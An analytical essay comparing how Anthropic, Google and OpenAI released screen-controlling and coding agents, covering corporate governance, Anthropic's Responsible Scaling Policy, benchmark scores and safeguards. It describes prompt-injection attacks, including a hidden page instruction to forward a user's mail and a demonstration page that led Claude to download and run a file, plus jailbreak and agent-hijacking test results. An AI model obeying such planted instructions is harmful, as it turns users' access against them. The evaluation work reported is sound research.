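# How Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released computer-use and coding agents, and what it shows about corporate structure

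## Agents that operate computers, and how their makers are governed

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software as a person does, by reading the screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. Coding agents read and edit files and run commands to do software work. Between October 2024 and June 2025, the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released both kinds. Anthropic was the first of the three to release screen control, in October 2024, and a coding agent for the terminal, in February 2025. Its founders set it up to put safety first and gave it an unusual legal structure to keep commercial pressure in check. That it released these agents first raises the question of what the structure restrains.

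### The agent loop

The model inside an agent is the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window. It takes in text and images and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a program that carries out the actions specified in that text and feeds the results back to the model.

Anthropic explains how computer use works in its developer documentation. The developer's program sends the model a user's request and a list of tools the model may call. When a tool would help, the model replies with a structured request, such as a left click at a given point on the screen. The program performs the click and sends back the result, usually as a new screenshot. The model then either makes another request or, once the task is complete, sends the user a plain message. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop", and it continues without human input between rounds unless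 the developer builds in a pause. The sample code in the documentation stops the loop after ten rounds so that a stuck agent cannot run up a large bill.

Suppose a user asks an agent that works through the screen to rename a file on the desktop from draft.txt to final.txt. The model first requests a screenshot, which shows an icon labeled draft.txt near the top left corner. It then requests a click 80 pixels across and 120 pixels down. The program that carries out the model's requests clicks there and returns another screenshot, with the icon highlighted. Next, the model requests the F2 key, which on many desktops opens the file's name for editing, followed by the text "final.txt" and the Enter key. One more screenshot shows the new name under the icon, and the model reports that it has finished.

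To click on something, Claude, Anthropic's model, must turn a picture of the screen into the coordinates of a point in it. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, his account of the tool on its first day, that previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably. Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 warns that Claude may still get coordinates wrong, that it may have trouble with dropdown menus and scrollbars, and that it sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. To catch this last problem, the documentation advises developers to ask for a screenshot after every step.

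A coding agent does the same job in the terminal, the text window in which a user types commands for the computer to run. The model requests the command `ls ~/Desktop`, which lists the files on the desktop, and the program returns the list as text. The list includes draft.txt, so the model requests `mv ~/Desktop/draft.txt ~/Desktop/final.txt`, which renames the file. A second `ls` confirms the new name. The loop is the same as before, but the model works with text instead of screenshots, and the job takes three requests instead of six.

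Screen control works with almost any program that a person can use, including old ones with no other interface, but it is slow. Terminal commands are quick and exact, and a single line can delete ten thousand files. Developers often combine the two. Anthropic's first release of computer use included separate tools for running terminal commands and editing text files.

### What changes when a model can act

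An agent's output is a click or a command that the program around it carries out within seconds, whereas in a chat, a person reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. Some actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, are hard to reverse. Errors also affect later actions, because each action changes what the model sees next. An agent has whatever access its user has given it, including access to a bank account if the browser is logged in to one.

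That access makes agents worth attacking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an agent will read, to turn it away from what its user asked. This works because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model in much the same form, as text or a picture of text, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model will treat the request as an order and the page as information. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page contains an instruction in pale grey type for AI assistants to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message to a stranger. A chatbot with no tools might give a confused answer after reading that page, but an agent with access to the mailbox could send the message.

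Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds on web pages or in images, even against the user's instructions. The company trained the model to resist such commands. It also runs classifiers, separate models that scan incoming screenshots for signs of an attack. If a classifier flags a possible attack, Claude asks the user for confirmation before its next action. Customers who run agents unsupervised can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off. Anthropic still advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

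A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. When Anthropic launched computer use, Willison explained, users had to provide the computer for Claude to control. The easiest way was a ready-made container, a sealed-off software environment that runs on the user's machine with its own Linux desktop and copy of Firefox. A stray click inside the container does not affect the files outside it. Anthropic recommends giving the container as few privileges as possible and restricting its internet access to a list of approved sites. Coding agents can also run in sandboxes, such as one that allows changes only inside a single project folder.

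A sandbox helps much less once the user gives the agent a password. An agent running inside a container can still send real emails, which is why Anthropic advises against giving the model login details where possible and warns that logging in raises the risk from prompt injection.

The other common safeguard is the approval prompt, in which the agent's software shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic suggests one before any action with meaningful real-world consequences, and before anything that needs the user's consent, such as a financial transaction or accepting terms of service. But each prompt takes time, and users who have to approve every click might as well do the job themselves. They also get little protection if they approve actions without reading them. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need approval, and the three companies have chosen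 differently.

### Release stages

AI developers, like other software companies, label their releases by how finished they are. A research preview is an early release, often to a limited group, that the developer describes as unfinished. A beta is a trial version, usually open to more people, whose features may still change or fail. General availability means the company offers the product to all its intended customers as a regular product.

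The company that makes a product chooses its release label, such as "beta", and the label alone gives little idea of how many people can use the product or how much damage it could do. Anthropic released computer use as a beta for developers, and any developer with access to the service could opt in by adding a line to each request naming the beta version they wanted. In September 2025, nearly a year after the launch, computer use was still labeled a beta in the documentation.

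### Google, the ordinary case

All three companies operate through corporations under the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate. Under Delaware law, a corporation's board of directors directs its business, so the board can order executives to hold back a product. Executives can also hold one back on their own authority. Stockholders ordinarily can do neither, but they elect the directors and can try to replace them if they dislike the board's decisions. A body can therefore have a great deal of power over board seats and none over products, or the reverse.

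Google has the standard corporate structure. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with no nonprofit parent and no duty in its charter to balance profit against a public purpose. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each. When Google announced its first browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024, those shares gave them a little over half of all votes, enough to elect the board. Legal authority over products runs from Alphabet's board to Google's executives, and no outside body has a right to stop a launch. Alphabet has the same legal form today.

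Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. This public promise was not legally binding, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), published by ABC News.

### OpenAI, from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit still controlled the business in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, its first screen-controlling agent. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, said in September 2025 that this older structure had explicitly subordinated all commercial interests to the company's mission and charter.

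The nonprofit's board had already used its power to dismiss the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that the board removed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted his removal.

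When OpenAI launched Operator, its first agent, it had a board committee that could, on paper, hold a model back. OpenAI had announced this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, about two weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major model releases and could delay one until the company had resolved any safety concerns. A separate Safety Advisory Group, drawn from staff across the company, assessed risks and made recommendations to the leadership.

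In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation answer mainly for shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a 26% stake in it.

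The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI provides for the nonprofit to keep control of the new corporation, which in practice means control of the board. According to Stokel-Walker, the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Not For Private Gain states more precisely that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them.

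Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, reports other conditions that affect the products themselves. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model or system. It can also halt the release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

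The committee can step in, but most releases don't require it to. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Mostly the same people hold these powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment from November 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. According to the assessment, the agreement required such an appointment by a deadline about six weeks after Christiano joined. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

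### Anthropic, its Trust and its shareholders

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it launched computer use in October 2024, and it still is. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

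Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how being a public benefit corporation changes a board's choices. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, on Gadinis's account, turning him down would have breached their duty to shareholders. The board of a public benefit corporation could have taken other considerations into account. Directors of such a company can therefore turn down money, but the corporate form does not require them to reject any particular product. Experts cited by ABC News also say that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

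Anthropic devised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to choose members of the company's board. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the mechanism in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a year before the company launched computer use. A special class of stock, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, at first one out of five and later three. The trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

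By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the certificate of incorporation in force just before the company went public. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected one. The Trust controlled the other four seats and had filled three of them. If the six directors split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

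Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and its share structure changed with the offering. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public, lists five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
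| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on general matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters only | No |

The Trust can now fill four board seats, and the founders can fill the other three. Investors who buy Class A shares on the stock exchange get a vote, but they cannot outvote the founders as long as the founders agree among themselves. If most of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% of the vote generally follows the way the Class A holders voted, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's close reading of the filing.

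The Trust does not have complete control over its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one seat is subject to a check. When the Trust nominates a particular "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the matter to a vote of employees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the same filing, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

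A supermajority of Anthropic's investors may also be able to terminate the Trust, according to a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June 2026. loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Both accounts date from before the offering.

The trustees have less formal power over products than over board seats. In describing the Trust, Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and the S-1 rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy. According to Popular AI, the Trust and the founders choose the directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, release and price Claude. A trustee who objected to a new agent could give advice. The Trust could also replace directors, but that takes time and would not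 by itself stop a launch planned for the next week.

The Trust still has at least some veto power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop company decisions, though the article's summary does not specify which. Under the certificate that loops examined, nobody could convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. That veto protects the Trust's own existence but does not let it block a product release.

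The legal power to stop a launch at Anthropic therefore rests with the executives and, above them, the board, much as it does at Google. The two companies differ in who picks the board and what the directors may take into account. It is less clear whether a dangerous release has to go to the board. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful model, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law did not recall any explicit requirement to defer to the board. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California names a committee.

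### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's more detailed rules about releases are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. The policy links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have, which come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024 Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model that reaches certain capability thresholds needs the stricter ASL-3 protections, which are a security standard, a deployment standard or both.

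Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, eight of them between September 2023 and May 2026. Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, a week before the computer-use launch. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 alongside it. The deployment plans mainly addressed misuse, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had four layers: controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that filter requests and answers as they happen, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for finding and blocking new ways around the safeguards. The security plans aimed to prevent theft of the model. An employee would need approval from more than one person to access its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

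The same update disclosed lapses under the first version. For example, Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

The thresholds apply to the model, whatever product it goes into. Those in Anthropic's log concern weapons and AI research. In March 2025, for example, the company separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The thresholds don't cover prompt injection or the risk that an agent clicks the wrong button. A computer-use agent does not trigger ASL-3 if its underlying model stays below the thresholds, however much access it has to a user's accounts.

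Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0 it publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. A small revision in early April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Employees who suspect a breach can report it through internal channels, which the company expanded in February.

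Version 3.2, in force from April 29, 2026, gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. Trustees could use a review's findings when choosing or removing directors, but Anthropic's summary of the change does not list any right for the Trust to delay a release during a review.

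## Anthropic's computer use, October 2024

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer through the screen. The upgraded model was available to all of Claude's users, but computer use was a public beta only for developers. They could use it through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' programs call the model, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Anthropic said it was releasing computer use early to get feedback from developers.

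Asana, Canva, DoorDash, Replit and two other companies had already begun trying computer use on tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps. Replit, which makes a coding agent, was using Claude to check apps while the agent was still building them. Any other developer with an API account could start on launch day. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a catalog of agents hosted at MIT, lists no identity checks or other restrictions on customers.

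Developers had to supply the computer that Claude controlled. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's earlier tool, Code Interpreter, ran a model's programs on computers that OpenAI hosted. Developers could use Anthropic's ready-made container for Claude, but they could also write a program that passed Claude's clicks to an everyday laptop with its owner's email open.

### From screenshot to click

Claude could click on things because Anthropic had trained it to count pixels in a screenshot. Models without this skill struggle to give mouse commands, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a second post from launch day. The post compares this difficulty to the trouble language models often have counting the A's in "banana".

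Anthropic also gave the model standing instructions, which Willison reprinted. They include the screen's width and height in pixels. The model should consult a screenshot before moving the cursor to an icon, and it should aim for the center of a button. It should wait and take another screenshot if a program is slow to open, and adjust the cursor's position and try again if a click has no effect.

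Anthropic advised developers not to send screenshots larger than about 1280 by 800 pixels, because resizing could cause problems. Suppose a screen measures 2560 by 1600 pixels, and the screenshot is shrunk to half that width and height before it reaches the model. A button 1200 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top then appears 600 pixels from the left and 300 from the top. Unless the developer's program doubles the coordinates the model returns, the click lands far above and to the left of the button.

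Anthropic used just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, to train Claude to use computers. For safety reasons, it kept the model off the internet during this training. The researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic attributes this to the combination of the training and Claude's existing abilities. A model can learn from text that a browser has an address bar, for instance, but it still has to learn to find the bar in a picture and click on it.

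Willison's trials on the first day fit that explanation. He asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it succeeded on the first attempt. It also wrote and ran small C programs, and installed software that the container lacked. It failed at a Sudoku puzzle, filling several squares with numbers that broke the rules.

Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. Scrolling, dragging and zooming were difficult or impossible for it. While Anthropic's staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long recording, and they lost all the footage. In another session, it interrupted a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

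### The OSWorld scores

Anthropic measured the new skill with a public test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which sets agents 369 tasks derived from real uses of a computer. The tasks involve web and desktop programs, files, and jobs that span several programs. The software is real and runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a physical one. Each task begins from a prepared state, and a script checks the result. If the task were to total a column in a spreadsheet, the script could open the saved file and look for the right number.

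Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark using only screenshots. The next-best screenshot-only system scored under 8%, and people complete roughly 70–75%. OSWorld also lets agents receive a text description of the screen. The original OSWorld paper tested several kinds of input, and its best model scored 12.24%, so Claude's lead over that model is smaller.

The 14.9% score was measured with the standard limit of 15 steps per task. Anthropic then improved the prompt and raised the limit to 50 steps. Its *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the new models, gives both sets of results.

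| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.00% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
| Everyday programs | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.51% |
| Professional programs | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.47% |
| Jobs across several programs | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.36% |

The fall in the first row is probably due to chance, since its margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Scores rose in all the other rows, but Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so it is unclear from these results how much each contributed. Even with 50 steps, Claude finished only about one in nine of the jobs that span several programs.

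By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on a repaired version of the test, higher than the human score on the original version. This figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) argues that OSWorld hides how and why an agent fails because it scores only the end result. A high score also doesn't show that an agent can resist an attack. In October 2024, though, low success rates offered some protection against misuse, because an agent that failed roughly four tasks in five, even when allowed extra steps, was a poor tool for large-scale fraud.

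### Safeguards against misuse

Most of the safeguards Anthropic ran itself were meant to stop customers from misusing Claude. Before the launch, its staff looked for ways to abuse computer use and found that someone might use it to create accounts or distribute content in bulk, get past age checks, or fill in forms abusively. They judged none of these risks imminent. Anthropic also built classifiers to detect when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring.

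With the US elections two weeks away, Anthropic set up monitoring for election-related requests and systems that nudged Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains or using government websites. It did this even though it thought computer use was too weak to add much to existing risks. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic still said it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media, and to impersonate people.

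The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, tested the upgraded model before its release and shared their initial findings with Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked with Anthropic on a separate assessment. Anthropic mentioned the institutes' testing in its launch post but gave no results. The institutes published their results four weeks later.

Their full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software development and the model's resistance to harmful requests. For the tasks that required action, the institutes gave the model a command line, a tool for running Python, file editors and, for hacking, tools for taking software apart. They did not give it control of a screen, so their tests of the model, which Anthropic was about to release, did not cover its main new feature.

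The upgrade looked modest on hacking. US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that the model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In the UK institute's tests, it solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model.

The safeguards did worse in tests where the UK institute asked the model to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, with simulated tools. The model complied with 12.9% of the plain requests, but with 84.4% when the testers put the same requests into a simple template reusable for any task. This was a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and warned against treating their results as a sign of whether the model was safe to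 release.

### Safeguards left to the developer

Developers had to provide most of the protection for users against attacks by other people. The model card recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to data and websites, and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. Anthropic's launch post advised starting with low-risk tasks, and its later documentation asked developers to warn their users about the risks and get their consent.

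Developers could ignore these recommendations and still use the beta, and their customers might not know that Anthropic had recommended a virtual machine.

Anthropic did some of this work itself by training the new models on examples of prompt injection, but it warned on launch day that such attacks could still succeed.

An outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, soon showed this happening. He made a web page with a request to download a file and launch it, and Claude did so. Willison added the result to his launch-day post as a demonstration of how easy the attack was. There might be little for such a program to steal in a fresh container, but on the developer's own laptop it could reach personal files. OpenAI staff later criticized Anthropic for releasing computer use with this weakness.

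### Anthropic's argument for releasing early

Anthropic argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. If so, the danger depends on how capable the underlying model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only ASL-2 safeguards, but later models would need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards because of catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic therefore thought it was probably better to introduce the feature right away and deal with its safety problems "before the stakes are too high" than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

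The model card explains why Anthropic thought computer use did not change the ASL-2 rating. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, screen control would add little unless the model also had the necessary knowledge and skills. In hacking, it might help novices run ready-made tools, but Anthropic thought that people who needed that much help would lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. On autonomy, Anthropic was watching for models that could do advanced software engineering by themselves, and it saw no sign that they would need to look at a screen to do so. Coding agents support this last point, since they work mainly with text.

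The policy's thresholds concern catastrophic risks, so Claude's ASL-2 rating was of little use for judging present-day harms, which Anthropic acknowledged were its chief concerns with computer use. The risk of catastrophe may have been low in October 2024, but a developer who gave Claude access to a work email account could still lose a great deal.

The argument also supports releasing almost any new feature now, because if models keep getting more capable, today's model is nearly always safer than next year's. The exception is introducing a new kind of agent on a model that already needs ASL-3, which the argument does not support.

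If Anthropic was right, the beta should have caused little serious harm, and outside use should have taught the company something it would otherwise have learned later, when the stakes were higher. The safeguards on computer use should also have been clearly better by the time its models needed ASL-3. The early release alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that only wanted to beat its competitors would also have released early.

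### What had changed by May 2025

Seven months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter ASL-3 tier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed the extra protection but could no longer rule it out. This supports one part of the October argument, that only a short time was left to try computer use on less dangerous models. If Anthropic had waited until the following summer, it might well have introduced the feature on a model under ASL-3.

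The relevant threshold for the change was a model's ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who wanted to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Computer use did not trigger the change. Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models on related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic listed better tool use and better performance on tasks with many steps among the improvements in this area. That fits its earlier worry that the ability to act could make a more knowledgeable model more dangerous.

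The new protections dealt with weapons and theft, as Anthropic had planned in October 2024. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The protections did little for a user whose agent had read a malicious web page.

Anthropic's account of how it developed the new classifiers does not mention the computer-use beta. The company credits research, testing by people who tried to break the classifiers, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It also consulted experts on biological weapons. The published evidence for ASL-3 does not show that the beta helped, though it may have done so in ways Anthropic did not describe.

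Anthropic's reasons for acting in May resembled its reasons in October. It wanted the protections in place before it strictly needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. But this time it was introducing safeguards early, even though the classifiers used extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic was willing to follow similar reasoning when it had no new product to gain, which makes it easier to believe that it meant the October argument.

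Anthropic made computer use easier to control with a new version of the tool, dated January 2025, that added dedicated actions for scrolling in any direction, holding down keys and waiting. These changes addressed problems Anthropic had described at launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models could use the new version.

Progress on prompt injection is harder to credit to the beta. Anthropic added classifiers that scan screenshots for attacks, and its documentation from later in 2025 describes them, but it is unclear whether they were in place by May. The same documentation still included the launch-day warning about prompt injection, word for word. Anthropic had therefore extended computer use to a model under ASL-3 without solving the best-known safety problem from the launch.

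Rehberger's attack was a demonstration and harmed no one. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument but is weak evidence for it, because few developers would have trusted such an unreliable agent with anything valuable, and victims of prompt injection may not realize they were attacked.

### Whether a closed trial would have taught the same

The best evidence on prompt injection comes from the US institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2025 it published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested agents that ran on the same upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent doing an ordinary job comes across hidden instructions to do something else.

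The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The institute's staff and colleagues from the UK institute then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. Although designed for a simulated office environment, the new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

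Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. The staff chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time at the first attempt and 80% when the testers tried each one 25 times. An attacker who can send a thousand emails at almost no cost has good reason to keep trying.

None of this required a public beta. The agents worked with simulated tools, and the only real computer access was to a command line inside a container. Both institutes had tested the model before its release, so Anthropic could have asked them to run this experiment then, with screen control added. It could also have invited Rehberger, or someone with his skills, to attack the new feature in private. Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3 show that private testing can work. Before releasing Claude Opus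 4, the company ran a bug bounty on its new classifiers with a group of outside researchers. The bounty and Anthropic's other tests turned up a small number of ways around the classifiers, and the company then found fixes.

But closed trials also miss things. The institutes wrote that they had limited time with the model, and that real users would probably find more ways past its safeguards. They thought monitoring a released model under realistic conditions would give more reliable results. A few invited testers cannot show which jobs thousands of developers will give an agent, or how many will skip the virtual machine. Invited testers also have less freedom than independent researchers to choose a target and publish the result, and publication can pressure a company to fix a problem.

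Anthropic could have tested computer use early while limiting access. The six companies already using it could have continued for a few months while paid attackers tested it and Anthropic studied the failures. By January, Anthropic could have known about attacks that worked four times out of five and still had about four months to run a wider beta before Claude Opus 4. The October argument is a good reason to start testing early, but it does not explain why every developer with an account needed access on the first day.

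## Google's Project Mariner, December 2024 to May 2026

Google announced its first browser agent, Project Mariner, on December 11, 2024, seven weeks after Anthropic released computer use. Mariner was an experimental extension for Google's Chrome browser, and only "trusted testers" could use it. Google presented it in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, a post by chief executive Sundar Pichai and two leaders of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The post described Mariner as "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks" but predicted rapid improvement. In Google's demonstration, Mariner took close to 12 minutes to look up contact details for four outdoor companies, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*.

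The number of testers is unclear. The Independent reported "a limited number", while Jaclyn Konzelmann, who led the project, later spoke of "a large group" in Sequoia Capital's May 2025 interview, *Google I/O Afterparty*. Either way, developers could not simply opt in, as they could with Claude.

Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on complete tasks on real websites. Google called this a state-of-the-art result. The score isn't directly comparable to Claude's 14.9% on OSWorld, because OSWorld is much harder. OpenAI's agent model later scored 87.0% on WebVoyager but only 38.1% on OSWorld, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025).

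Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab, so the user could see each step as it happened. It also asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as buying something. Google was training the model to put the user's instructions ahead of any it found in emails, documents or websites. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee, helped identify risks, but Pichai's post does not indicate whether the committee had asked for the trial to be small.

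### Ten tasks at once

Konzelmann told Sequoia Capital that testers enjoyed watching Mariner take over the mouse but soon asked for control of their browsers back. In May 2025 Google moved the agent's work onto virtual machines in the cloud. According to Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, users could now hand over up to ten tasks and do other things while Mariner worked. They could also record themselves doing a task, and Mariner would turn the recording into a list of steps they could edit and reuse.

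Google opened this version to adults in the United States who subscribed to AI Ultra. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Axios' *Google is putting more AI in more places* (2025). Google still called Mariner a research prototype. The price limited the number of users but did not select for people who were good at supervising an agent.

Google's help page *How to use Project Mariner* describes Mariner's controls. Mariner was supposed to ask for approval before it accepted terms of service or completed a payment, and to decline harmful tasks and some that broke Google's rules on generative AI use. When a site required a password or card details, it could pause and ask the user to take over. Google warned that all of these safeguards might fail. It told users to supervise Mariner closely when a mistake could matter, for example when it was logged in to a sensitive account.

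That advice was hard to reconcile with a product built to run ten tasks in the background. Once the user had logged in to a website, Mariner could act in their account without anyone watching. Konzelmann said testers wanted a summary at the end so they could check the work without sitting through it, but by then the agent might already have sent the wrong email.

### A model for developers

Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, promised developers access to Mariner's computer-use abilities that summer. Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which sell automation software, were already testing them. Google released the abilities more widely on October 7, 2025, almost a year after Anthropic's beta, in a public preview announced in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). The preview used the same agent loop as Claude. Google had designed the model mainly for browsers,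 and it was not yet ready to control a desktop.

Google's model card compares it with its rivals. Some of the scores come from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's agent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, official leaderboard | 88.9% | No score | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager, run by Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
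| Online-Mind2Web, official leaderboard | 69.0% | No score | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web, run by Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 44.3% |
| OSWorld, developers' own figures | Not supported | 61.4% | 38.1% |

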